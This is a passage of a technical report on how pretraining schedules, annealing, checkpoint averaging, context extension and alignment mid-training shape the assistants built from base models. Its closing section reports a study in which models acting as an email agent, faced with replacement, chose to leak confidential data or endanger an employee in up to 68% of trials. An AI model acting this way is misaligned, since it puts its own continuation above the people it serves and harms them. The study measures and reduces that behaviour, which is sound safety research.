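The formula includes the planned length of the run, $T$, so the developer has to choose it in advance. Extending the run requires changing the schedule, and any checkpoint from the middle of the run has already gone through part of the decay. The smaller Olmo 3 model's cosine schedule was planned for 5 trillion tokens, but the Allen Institute stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. The institute cut the larger model's cosine schedule short at 5.5 trillion.

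In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the smaller model's pretraining on Google's chips, using a single cosine learning-rate schedule instead of two stitched together. They finished at the same loss, so the change made no visible difference to how well the model predicted text. They had not yet run post-training, so it is unknown whether the two base models would produce the same assistant.

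Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) lets the developer decide later how long to train, because the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only at the end. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models tested in Japanese and English, describes one use of this schedule. Whenever the developers needed a finished checkpoint, they branched a copy off the constant-rate run and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero, so the main run could continue unchanged. In the first phase of training, the decay took 100,000 steps for one model and 50,000 for another.

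This flexibility seems to sacrifice little performance. In a trial of about 2 trillion tokens, the LLM-jp-4 developers found that long WSD decays beat cosine on loss and on tests in both languages. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on small models, found that a decay over the last 20% of training matched cosine exactly, with a loss of 3.125, while decays of 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172. Oddly, the 10% decay did worse than no decay (3.188). Noise between runs may explain some of these differences, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

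Bases described as "from the same run" can differ a lot in their training if the run was branched. Suppose a developer trains a model on 9.9 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. It then anneals one copy of the last checkpoint on 100 billion tokens of web text and another on 100 billion tokens rich in code and conversations. It also anneals a copy of the checkpoint at 6 trillion tokens. All three bases come from the same run. The first two share 99% of their training, but the third missed 3.9 trillion tokens that the others trained on.

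Annealing the same checkpoint on the same data can still produce different bases. In a preliminary experiment, *WSM* (2025) repeatedly annealed a single checkpoint taken after 7 trillion tokens, each time on 100 billion tokens from the same dataset, and changed only the curve along which the learning rate fell to zero. A curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens gave the best benchmark scores. Wen proposes a variant of WSD in which training resumes from the annealed checkpoint, not from the point where the copy branched off. Later bases then descend from the annealed one, whereas in ordinary WSD they share only the training before the branch.

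### How much the last tokens count

The last 1% of the tokens can have much more than 1% of the influence on the final weights. The reason lies in AdamW, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into updates) that most developers use. At each step AdamW shrinks every weight slightly and then adds an update:

$$\theta_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the rescaled gradient and $\lambda$, the weight decay, sets how strongly the weights shrink. Writing $\alpha_t=\eta_t\lambda$ turns this into

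$$\theta_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{t-1}+\alpha_t\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

which is the formula for a moving average. The new value is mostly the old average, plus a small portion of the newest item. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) pointed this out, and *Straight to Zero* extended it to changing learning rates.

Each step multiplies the contribution of everything before it by $1-\alpha_t$. Over the last $N$ steps these factors multiply to roughly $\exp(-\lambda\sum\eta)$, where the sum runs over the learning rates of those steps. That is the portion left for all earlier training, so the last $N$ steps supply

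$$1-\exp\left(-\lambda\sum\eta\right)$$

Suppose a run uses 10 trillion tokens at 8 million per step, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. The rate falls linearly to zero over the last 100 billion tokens, which take 12,500 steps. The mean rate over those steps is 0.00015, so the rates add up to 1.875. Multiplying by the weight decay gives 0.1875, and $1-\exp(-0.1875)$ is about 0.17, so the anneal supplies about 17% of the average with 1% of the tokens.

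The same 100 billion tokens would have a very different share under other schedules:

| Learning rate over the last 100 billion tokens | Share of the average |
|---|---|
| stays at 0.0003 | 31% |
| falls in a straight line to zero | 17% |
| end of a cosine over the whole run, down to a tenth of the peak | 3.7% |
| end of a cosine over the whole run, down to zero | 0.003% |

Late data has more influence because the average gives updates less weight as they age. At the peak learning rate in this example, the contribution of old updates falls by nearly two thirds every 267 billion tokens. The first row shows that annealing does not cause this extra influence. Lowering the rate slows the decay and reduces noise by spreading the average over more updates.

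Meta's Llama 3 is a real case near the bottom of the table. Meta annealed its models on the training questions from two mathematics tests and reported strong gains for the model with 8 billion weights but none for the one with 405 billion. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) suggests that the larger model did not improve because its anneal covered only 40 million tokens, or about three steps, while the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero. Those steps could change the weights very little, whatever the data contained.

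The moving average doesn't measure what a model has learned. In the illustrative run, the first 9 trillion tokens supply less than 3% of the average, yet nobody would expect the model to lose nearly everything it learned from them. Later updates depend on earlier ones because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier training produced. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges in a footnote that the averaging picture leaves this out. So the anneal's 17% is its share of a sum of updates, which doesn't mean that 17% of the model's knowledge or character comes from it.

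Bergsma, Dey and Hestness tested more directly how well a model retains data from different moments in training. They measured the loss of finished models on the original training batches, in the order they were used. The loss was lowest on batches from a particular stretch of training, whose position depended mainly on the learning rates and weight decay. Batches from early in training had less effect on the finished model than the moving average predicts, so they added a correction for how far training had progressed.

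They then trained ten copies of a 610-million-weight model on 50 billion tokens, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of each run. The model predicted code best when that text came where the retention curve had shown the lowest loss. The best place was before the drop when the learning rate fell abruptly to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and slightly before the end when the rate declined steadily to zero. Two developers could therefore use identical documents and token counts and still get different bases if one put the special data in the last steps and the other put it a little earlier.

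### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can also reduce noise by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. If it averages four checkpoints saved while training at a constant learning rate, updates made before the first save are present in all four, while those made between the third and fourth saves are present only in the last and count for a quarter as much. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of late updates, much as lowering the learning rate does. *WSM* replaces the decay phase with checkpoint merging, though *Straight to Zero* cites earlier work in which averaging was usually less effective than a real decay.

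Averaging can also combine several annealed copies of a model, as the Allen Institute did for the larger Olmo 3 model. Mo and colleagues report that the institute had already made the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model by averaging three mid-training runs of 50 billion tokens each, with the data in a different random order in each run. For the 13-billion-weight model, it averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

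When checkpoints are averaged, a model's lineage splits and then rejoins. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore has no single count of tokens trained on after general pretraining. The count could be 100 billion or 300 billion along one path, or 600 billion across all paths.

### A better base can make a worse assistant

Developers often compare candidate checkpoints by their benchmark scores. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72.7 billion weights that participants trained jointly over the internet. It reports scores from immediately before and after an anneal of 14.2 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the run. The MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, fell from 81.4 to 80.6, and scores on three other simple tests also fell slightly. Most people would still pick the annealed checkpoint as the better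 base, but these scores don't show how much of the change came from the falling learning rate and how much from the data.

For an assistant, a checkpoint's performance after post-training matters more than its performance before. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining can make performance after post-training worse. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the Anthropic-HH conversations, using the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But compared with the assistant made from the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, the one made from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the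 level of an assistant made after 1.5 trillion tokens.

The group called this catastrophic overtraining, though the loss was only 2 to 3%. It did not find the effect in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had trained on about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller one. The larger Olmo 3 model had about 170, so the effect may not occur in models of that size at current training lengths.

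Another weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison was that the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more tokens and also had lower learning rates. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and annealed the learning rate to zero for every model. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best fine-tuning rate for each model helped, but with enough pretraining, prediction of web text still got worse after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

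Three research groups followed this up in 2026, and all three looked at how sharply the loss curves around the base model's weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the basic reasoning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the loss on the original pretraining text rises by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

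where $\kappa$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the move. At the bottom of a narrow valley, even a small step sideways climbs a steep wall. On a broad valley floor, the same step costs little.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate causes much of the problem. At a high rate, the steps are too large for the weights to stay in narrow valleys of the loss, but they can settle there as the rate falls. They estimated sharpness at successive checkpoints of five models. In the two that used WSD, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. For SmolLM3, the amount forgotten in fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

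Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational, and their fine-tuning experiments mostly used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The number of training tokens may also matter. Springer's small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained longer were more fragile. But a longer cosine schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so those experiments don't fully separate the effect of token count from that of the learning rate.

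In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving out the decay. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several learning rate schedules, including one that kept the rate at its peak until the end. They then fine-tuned each base model on Tülu 3 examples, searching for the best fine-tuning rate each time. The table shows the difference, in points, between the model with no decay and the best model with decay.

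| Training before fine-tuning | Weights | As a base | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining | 1 billion | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| pretraining | 8 billion | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| pretraining and mid-training | 1 billion | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| pretraining and mid-training | 8 billion | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| pretraining on 2 trillion tokens | 1 billion | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| the same, with 500 billion tokens of mid-training | 1 billion | −0.3 | +1.4 |

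In all six comparisons, the model trained without learning-rate decay performed worse as a base model but better after fine-tuning. The gains are small, and Yano and colleagues stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning might enlarge or erase them. Their tests mainly measured ability, though they also covered instruction following and truthfulness. The consistency is still impressive, and it gives developers a reason to build an assistant from a checkpoint that performs worse as a base model.

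A shorter anneal may produce a slightly worse base model that handles further training better. Watts and colleagues trained models of 60 million weights on 192 billion tokens and varied the length of the anneal. Annealing over 20% of training gave the best base model. The shortest anneal they tried, 5%, gave the best balance between learning new code and retaining old text.

They also started from an OLMo 2 checkpoint with a billion weights, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and mid-trained two copies of it for 50 billion tokens each. They trained one with ordinary AdamW and the other with sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each update at a slightly worse point nearby and so steers the weights towards flatter regions. The second base model forgot 31% less than the first when both were fine-tuned on mathematics.

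*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine one-billion-parameter base models, covering three learning rates and three levels of weight decay, after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets. At each learning rate, higher weight decay led to better fine-tuned models, and the model that performed best before fine-tuning did not always perform best afterward.

### The published base and the real starting point

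An assistant released alongside a base model sometimes started from that base, but readers can't assume it did, because the developer has different reasons for choosing each checkpoint. People judge a published base by its benchmark scores, which favours the annealed version. The assistant's starting point only has to produce a good assistant, and the experiments without learning-rate decay suggest that a different checkpoint may do that better. No public evidence shows how often large developers choose a different checkpoint for this reason.

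Timing can also cause a mismatch. With WSD, a developer might anneal a branch at 8 trillion tokens, publish it as the base, continue the main run to 10 trillion and build the assistant from a later branch. The published base and the assistant would then come from the same run, but the assistant would not be built from the published checkpoint. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has a similar relation to the published K2 base.

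Later training stages add more candidates for the base model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the decay phase and then to a twentieth during long-context extension. The checkpoints before the decay, after it and after the extension could each reasonably be called "Trinity Large base". For two smaller models in the family, the developers raised the rate again to a tenth of the peak before the extension and then lowered it back to zero, so base training continued after the first anneal.

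Publishing a checkpoint from before the anneal would be useful in its own right. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained without learning-rate decay because they adapt better, and IMU-1's developers value constant-rate checkpoints because these can be trained on new data before a final decay. But anyone who fine-tuned such a checkpoint and compared the result with the developer's own assistant would need to know whether the developer had annealed the checkpoint before fine-tuning it.

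To settle that, a developer would have to identify the starting checkpoint and any annealing or averaging that produced it. For the illustrative run, it would be enough to state that the developer took the checkpoint at step 1,237,500, annealed it for a further 12,500 steps on a named data mix, and began post-training from the result, with no averaging. "Built on our 10-trillion-token base" would be equally true of a sibling annealed on different data, and about 17% of that sibling's moving average would come from other updates.

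## Long-context extension

Even when a developer names the annealed checkpoint, the assistant may be built from a later one, because many developers train the base model again to handle longer inputs. DeepSeek-V3's general pretraining used pieces of text of at most about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, while the finished assistant accepts 128,000 tokens, enough for a full-length novel. Context extension is partly a change of settings and partly continued pretraining, often on 100 billion tokens or more, and developers choose some of that text for its length.

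### Why a model trained on short inputs fails on long ones

A language model relates tokens through attention, which compares the lists of numbers representing two tokens and produces a score that determines how much one token affects the other. The comparison ignores word order, so developers have to build positions into the numbers. Tu and colleagues compared the extension recipes of 13 models, all of which do this with rotary position embedding. This method groups the numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a hand on a dial, and turns the hand further for tokens that come later in the text. The score then depends on the angle between the two tokens' hands, which reflects how far apart the tokens are.

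Each pair turns at its own speed. With $d$ numbers in the list, pair $j$ turns by

$$\theta_j = b^{-2j/d}$$

radians per token, where $j$ counts from 0 and $b$ is a constant called the base frequency (nothing to do with base models). Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever $b$ is, and later pairs turn more and more slowly. Suppose $d$ is 128 and $b$ is 10,000. Pair 56 then turns by $10{,}000^{-0.875}$, or about 0.000316 radians per token. Raising $b$ to a million slows it to 0.0000056.

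| Base frequency | Angle between tokens 4,000 apart | Angle between tokens 32,000 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 72° | 580° |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3° | 10° |

If the model trained on inputs of 4,000 tokens with the lower base, this pair never turned by more than 72 degrees. On an input of 32,000 tokens, it can turn more than one and a half times, and the model has had no training at most of those angles. With the higher base, the angle at the longest distance falls within the range the model trained on. Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, two Chinese open models, both raised the base from 10,000 to a million. But the angle for a token 4,000 places back has now dropped from 72 degrees to 1.3, so the model needs further training to interpret the angles correctly.

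Position interpolation, another way to extend context, divides every position by a fixed factor. This slows the rotation of every pair of dimensions equally and can make the order of neighbouring words harder to distinguish. YaRN, which DeepSeek used, combines interpolation with a change of base, in proportions that vary by pair.

The model needs training on long documents as well as new angles, because training on 4,000-token pieces never rewards the use of a fact from 30,000 tokens earlier. Long documents alone are not enough either. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of extending a coding model with 12 billion weights from the software company JetBrains. They scored each version on RULER, a set of tests that involve finding and using information in a long input. At 64,000 tokens, the version with unchanged positions scored 0.33 and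 the version with a higher base in every layer scored 0.52. The best version, which scored 0.64, applied YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole input. The other three quarters of the layers look back only 1,024 tokens and need no adjustment. A prompt-formatting fault lowered all the scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.

Most developers lengthen the inputs in stages, because attention compares each token with all earlier ones and long inputs take a lot of compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek ran 1,000 steps on batches of 1,920 inputs of 32K tokens, then 1,000 steps on batches of 480 inputs of 128K tokens. Each phase used about 63 million tokens per step, or about 63 billion in total.

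### How much text, and how much of it long

Where developers gave a token count for the extension, Tu and colleagues found that it ranged from about 20 billion to about 800 billion.

| Model | Input length | Extension tokens | Share of long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 8,000 to 128,000, in six stages | about 800 billion | not given |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4,000 to 16,000 | 250 billion | 30% |
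| LongCat-Flash (Meituan) | 8,000 to 32,000 to 128,000 | 100 billion | 25% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | up to 32,000 | 100 billion | 75% |
| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | up to 32,000, then 256,000 | 20 billion | 25% |

Extending a model to a longer context doesn't necessarily take more training tokens. Microsoft used 250 billion tokens to reach a context length of 16,000, while Tencent used 20 billion to reach 256,000. Mellum 2 suggests that the adjustment itself can take relatively few tokens. Kojic and colleagues trained for 117 billion tokens, but after the first 30 billion the RULER scores were already within about a point of their final values. They continued because the router, which sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks, was still adapting to long inputs. Roughly three quarters of the extension therefore barely moved the scores it was meant to raise, but it kept changing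 the weights.

Tu and colleagues describe a mix of 70–75% short text and 25–30% long text as the usual practice. The short text serves as replay. Only five of the 13 developers disclosed a share, and three of those shares fall in that range. The exceptions are Qwen3 and MiniCPM (44%).

Replay does not always preserve performance on short inputs. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) reports steady results on short tasks even with 60% long text, and attributes them to a high-quality mix of short text. *OctoLong* (2026), which describes a similar extension on about 50 billion tokens, warns that losses on short inputs can persist despite such mixing. The effect of long text also depends on the training stage. Earlier work on continued pretraining had found that it harmed short-task performance, but *When Long Helps Short* (2025) finds that models given supervised fine-tuning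 only on long examples do at least as well on short tasks as those fine-tuned only on short ones.

### Choosing long text means choosing a kind of text

Few ordinary web pages run to 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 words, so developers who want many documents of that length rely mainly on books and code. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* describes a common way to get more long text, which is to join all the files in a software repository into one document. This gave 98.8 billion tokens of long text from code, compared with 33.2 billion from books. Code alone gave the best results on finding items in a long input, books helped more with summarizing and with learning from examples in the prompt, and an equal mix was best overall.

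Two developers can therefore extend the same checkpoint to the same length, with the same number of tokens, but train it on different text. *OctoLong* used a mix in which 9.5% of the tokens came from books and 12% from code assembled across related repositories. Its control, a replication of the older recipe, used 30% books and none of the new code data. At 50 billion tokens, the control mix would contain about 10 billion more tokens of books.

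The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) found that training on code repositories joined into long documents improved coding ability as well as the handling of long inputs. The InternLM2 developers also kept long books and code in the data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that the model would keep its ability to handle long inputs. Post-training therefore included some data that resembles extension data.

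Newer sources of long text more closely resemble an assistant's own output. A reasoning trace on a hard problem or a transcript of an AI agent working through a repository can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so both easily pass a filter that selects long documents.

Kojic and colleagues ran into this problem with Mellum 2. They started from the data mix of the last pretraining phase, which was 59% code, 18% mathematics and 23% web text, and added agent transcripts from their fine-tuning collection. Long reasoning traces dominated the longest documents and skewed the model towards reasoning-style output at the expense of other behaviour on long inputs, so the team cut them back. The team observed this during a training run and did not report a controlled comparison of the two mixes. Still, a habit of reasoning at length is part of a model's manner, and here it appeared before post-training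 began, as a side effect of selecting for length.

A long-input benchmark would probably not have revealed it. When the team tried several mixes, the scores were very similar. Adding the long-document mix that the Allen Institute had used for Olmo 3 lowered the RULER score by only 2 to 3 points. Two bases can score nearly the same on long inputs after training on quite different text.

JetBrains built two assistants from the extended Mellum 2 checkpoint, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, so they differ only in post-training. It fine-tuned both on the same collection of data but processed that data differently for each. JetBrains also released the base checkpoint from before the extension, so outsiders can study the extension separately.

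The source of a model's self-description is harder to trace. In early fine-tuning runs without examples about the model's identity, Mellum 2's outputs consistently described it as an AI assistant developed by Google, although JetBrains had used no Google model to generate its data. The claim could have come from the web, from someone else's dataset or from any of the training stages. JetBrains corrected the error in post-training with a small set of self-identification dialogues, each repeated three times.

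### TeleChat2: extension and annealing in one stage

JetBrains lowered Mellum 2's learning rate to zero before the extension and then raised it again. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese model family whose developer, TeleAI, extended the context while lowering the learning rate. TeleAI increased the input length from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, then 128,000 and, for the smaller model, 256,000. It raised the base frequency from 1 million to 8 million and then 40 million.

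The team sorted its text into five bands by length and mixed the shortest band with the rest in a 7 to 3 ratio. It also gave extra weight to exams and code within every band. So length, subject matter and learning rate all changed in the same stage, and the family has no checkpoint that isolates the effect of the longer inputs.

Each new phase started from weights saved a third of the way through the previous one. If every full phase took 50 billion tokens, the figure that Wang and colleagues call sufficient, the team trained on 150 billion tokens to reach a 256,000-token context. Only about 83 billion of those tokens (17, then 17, then 50) contributed to the final weights, because each new phase left out the last two thirds of the previous phase's training. The team then averaged the last five checkpoints.

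TeleAI post-trained TeleChat2 directly from the resulting base. TeleChat2.5 and its reasoning counterpart, T1, first went through continued pretraining on specialized data. Comparing either model with TeleChat2 therefore includes the effect of that extra step, which TeleChat2.5 and T1 have in common.

### DeepSeek V3 and V3.1

DeepSeek disclosed the size of the extension for both V3 and V3.1, so they are the clearest case of two assistants separated by this step. Neither is recent, since NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) dates a V4 model to July 2026.

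V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at the 4,000-token length, then on about 126 billion in the two extension phases. (One table by Tu and colleagues counts the last 500 billion tokens of general pretraining as the extension, but in DeepSeek's own report those came earlier and were still at 4,000.) For V3.1, DeepSeek collected additional long documents and enlarged both phases:

| Phase | V3 | V3.1 | Increase |
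|---|---|---|---|
| inputs of 32,000 tokens | about 63 billion | 630 billion | 10-fold |
| inputs of 128,000 tokens | about 63 billion | 209 billion | 3.3-fold |
| total | about 126 billion | 839 billion | 6.7-fold |

In its release note, DeepSeek rounds the total to 840 billion tokens and describes the training as "continued pretraining for long context extension on top of V3". V3 could already handle 128,000 tokens, and the maximum input length did not change. The additional text may have improved how well the model uses long inputs, but it wasn't needed to reach that length.

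DeepSeek doesn't give the shares of books, code, transcripts or short text. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) reports that the developers of that earlier coding model raised the proportion of long documents during its extension. If they did the same for V3.1, the base was trained on several hundred billion tokens from a mix weighted towards whatever long text DeepSeek had found. V3.1-Base was trained on 713 billion more tokens than V3-Base if it branched off before V3's own extension, and 839 billion more if it branched off afterwards.

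How far the extension moved the weights depends on the learning rate, which DeepSeek published only for V3 (0.0000073 in both phases). If V3.1 used the same rate, batch size and weight decay (0.1), its extension took about 13,300 steps. If AdamW's weights are treated as a moving average of its updates, those steps contribute about 1% of the final average, compared with 0.15% for V3's 2,000 steps. Even these small shares may affect behaviour, because V3's supervised fine-tuning, which was meant to change its behaviour, used a lower learning rate that started at 0.000005 and fell from there.

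DeepSeek published V3.1's scores next to those of V3-0324, a version of V3 from March 2025. In its announcement of V3-0324, DeepSeek (2025) mentions better reasoning, web design and tool use but says nothing about the base model. In non-thinking mode, which answers without a reasoning trace, V3.1 did much better than V3-0324 on agent tasks. Its score rose from 45.4 to 66.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and from 13.3 to 31.3 on Terminal-Bench. On a 2025 mathematics competition, its score fell from 51.3 to 49.8.

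DeepSeek attributes the gains in tool use and agent tasks to post-training. It may well be right, and it can run internal comparisons that outsiders can't. But extra training on long inputs should also help with agent tasks, which produce long histories of commands and results, and the base may have become better at code if the new documents included many repositories. The gains in the published scores could come from post-training, the extra training of the base, or both.

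The same applies to any difference in character. The chat template, the fixed layout around each message, also changed. V3.1 receives an extra marker before every answer, even in non-thinking mode, so the two models receive the same question in slightly different forms.

V3 and R1, DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, are a much better pair to compare. The survey *DeepSeek* (2025) describes how both were trained from V3-Base. V3 went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and R1 went through several rounds of the same methods. Differences between them can therefore be attributed to post-training, but similarities don't necessarily come from the shared base, because DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning. V3.1 also allows a comparison within a single model. Its thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights, so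 any difference in manner between them comes from the template and the reasoning that precedes the answer.

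## Identical fine-tuning after different mid-training

Unlike the comparison of DeepSeek V3 with V3.1, a controlled experiment can separate the effects of the base model from those of post-training by varying only the training that comes before post-training. If the finished assistants differ in character by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the base. Most such experiments use alignment mid-training, in which a base model trains on documents about how an AI should or does behave.

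### Why examples don't settle values

Fine-tuning examples show the right answer in particular situations, but usually not the reason for it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The examples fit an assistant that favours affordable things, one that favours American things, and one whose preferences are only about cheese. All three would give the same answers throughout the fine-tuning data and differ only on other topics, such as cars or trade policy.

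Bayes' rule shows why more examples of the same kind don't help. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a taste for affordable things explains the answers, $N$ the hypothesis that national loyalty does, and $D$ the fine-tuning data. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid N)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(N)}$$

Both hypotheses predict the cheese answers equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. If affordability was four times as likely as national loyalty before fine-tuning, it is still four times as likely afterward, however many examples there are. Training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it has a roughly similar effect, because many settings of the weights fit the examples and the one training reaches depends on where it started.

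*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models attribute a user's choices to moral values or to superficial features when the examples fit both explanations. Nine models saw a series of choices by an invented user, in which a moral value was always paired with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an option that avoided harm and used formal language to one that served justice and used informal language. The models then had to predict which option the user would choose when the pairing was swapped. They picked the one that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling them to go by the value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below chance.

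That benchmark put its examples in the prompt and changed no weights, so the 30% may not carry over to fine-tuning. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model will learn the value a developer intended when a simpler pattern fits equally well.

### The cheese experiment

A model spec, such as Anthropic's constitution, sets out how a developer wants its model to behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, proposed training a model on many synthetic documents that discuss its spec before fine-tuning it on examples of the behaviour. They suspected that alignment training often generalizes badly because the examples don't specify the intended principle. The documents are meant to supply that principle in advance.

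To test this, they wrote two specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences for different reasons. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. Both copies then went through supervised fine-tuning on the same cheese conversations.

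The two assistants generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper items in areas the fine-tuning did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training seeds, so they don't depend on a single run. Someone who knew only that both assistants came from Llama 3.1 8B and had the same fine-tuning could not explain the difference.

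To test whether the cheese conversations added anything to what the documents taught directly, Li and colleagues trained copies on the documents and general instruction data but no cheese conversations. These copies showed the value less strongly in new areas than copies that also got the conversations.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter check. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value on the test, the effect that depends on combining the two stages is

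$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model with neither kind of training favours the affordable item 30% of the time. Training on the cheese conversations alone raises this to 35%, and training on the documents alone raises it to 45%. If the two gains added up, a model with both kinds of training would reach 50%. If it reaches 65% instead, $I$ is 15 points, and the documents must have changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. The proposed mechanism predicts a positive $I$, but Baines and colleagues found it small and inconsistent when they repeated the experiment on six models.

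The size of $I$ matters less for judging a "same base" claim than for understanding the mechanism. Even if $I$ were zero, a model that the documents had moved from 30% to 45% would still differ, after the same fine-tuning, from a sibling that had never seen them, and the cause would still lie before post-training. A positive $I$ complicates the claim further, because the difference might be small or absent in the base models and appear only after post-training.

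Baines and colleagues also built a version with tighter controls, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. In one set of documents, the clerks rank crews by qualifications and fair turns, following a charter with no mention of price. In the other, they choose the cheapest crew. A planning model that was given neither rule chose the titles, audiences and summaries for both sets, so the two sets differ in little besides the rule.

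The group trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of either charter documents or profit documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Every copy then got the same instruction training and the same 8,192 example assignments, in which the right crew under the charter was always also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter and the lowest price led to different choices, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

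This result is very clear, but it depends on the fine-tuning data staying ambiguous, since a small share of examples that contradicted the documents greatly weakened the effect.

### Agents that find out they may be replaced

The cheese and trading ship examples are deliberately artificial, but Li and colleagues also tested conduct that matters for safety. In this test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, each with a single question and answer, and nothing resembling a long task with tools in which such a temptation appears partway through.

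The spec for this test dealt with self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. The table shows how often the models chose a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
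|---|---|---|
| none of the new training | 68% | 54% |
| fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| spec documents, then the same kind of fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The drop from 68% to 5% is the combined effect of both stages. The last two rows use the same fine-tuning, so comparing them isolates the effect of the documents. The difference is 43 points for Qwen2.5 but only 7 for Qwen3, and it narrowed to about 3 points for Qwen3 when Baines and colleagues retested the released checkpoints. The documents also reduced the need for written reasoning in the examples. With both models, documents followed by examples without reasoning did better than examples with reasoning but no documents.

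Li and colleagues added the documents to Qwen models that Alibaba had already turned into assistants, whereas the cheese experiment started from a base model. The order in Li's tests was Alibaba's post-training, then the documents, then the new fine-tuning. That is closer to further training somebody else's finished assistant than to mid-training as this report uses the term. The cheese experiment is therefore better evidence about mid-training, although the behaviour it measured was trivial.

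Li and colleagues also tested whether more fine-tuning could make up for the missing documents. They kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The models trained on the documents did better at every size. On Qwen2.5, these models needed about one fortieth as many examples to reach the same score as models trained without the documents, and on Qwen3 about one tenth when the examples included reasoning.

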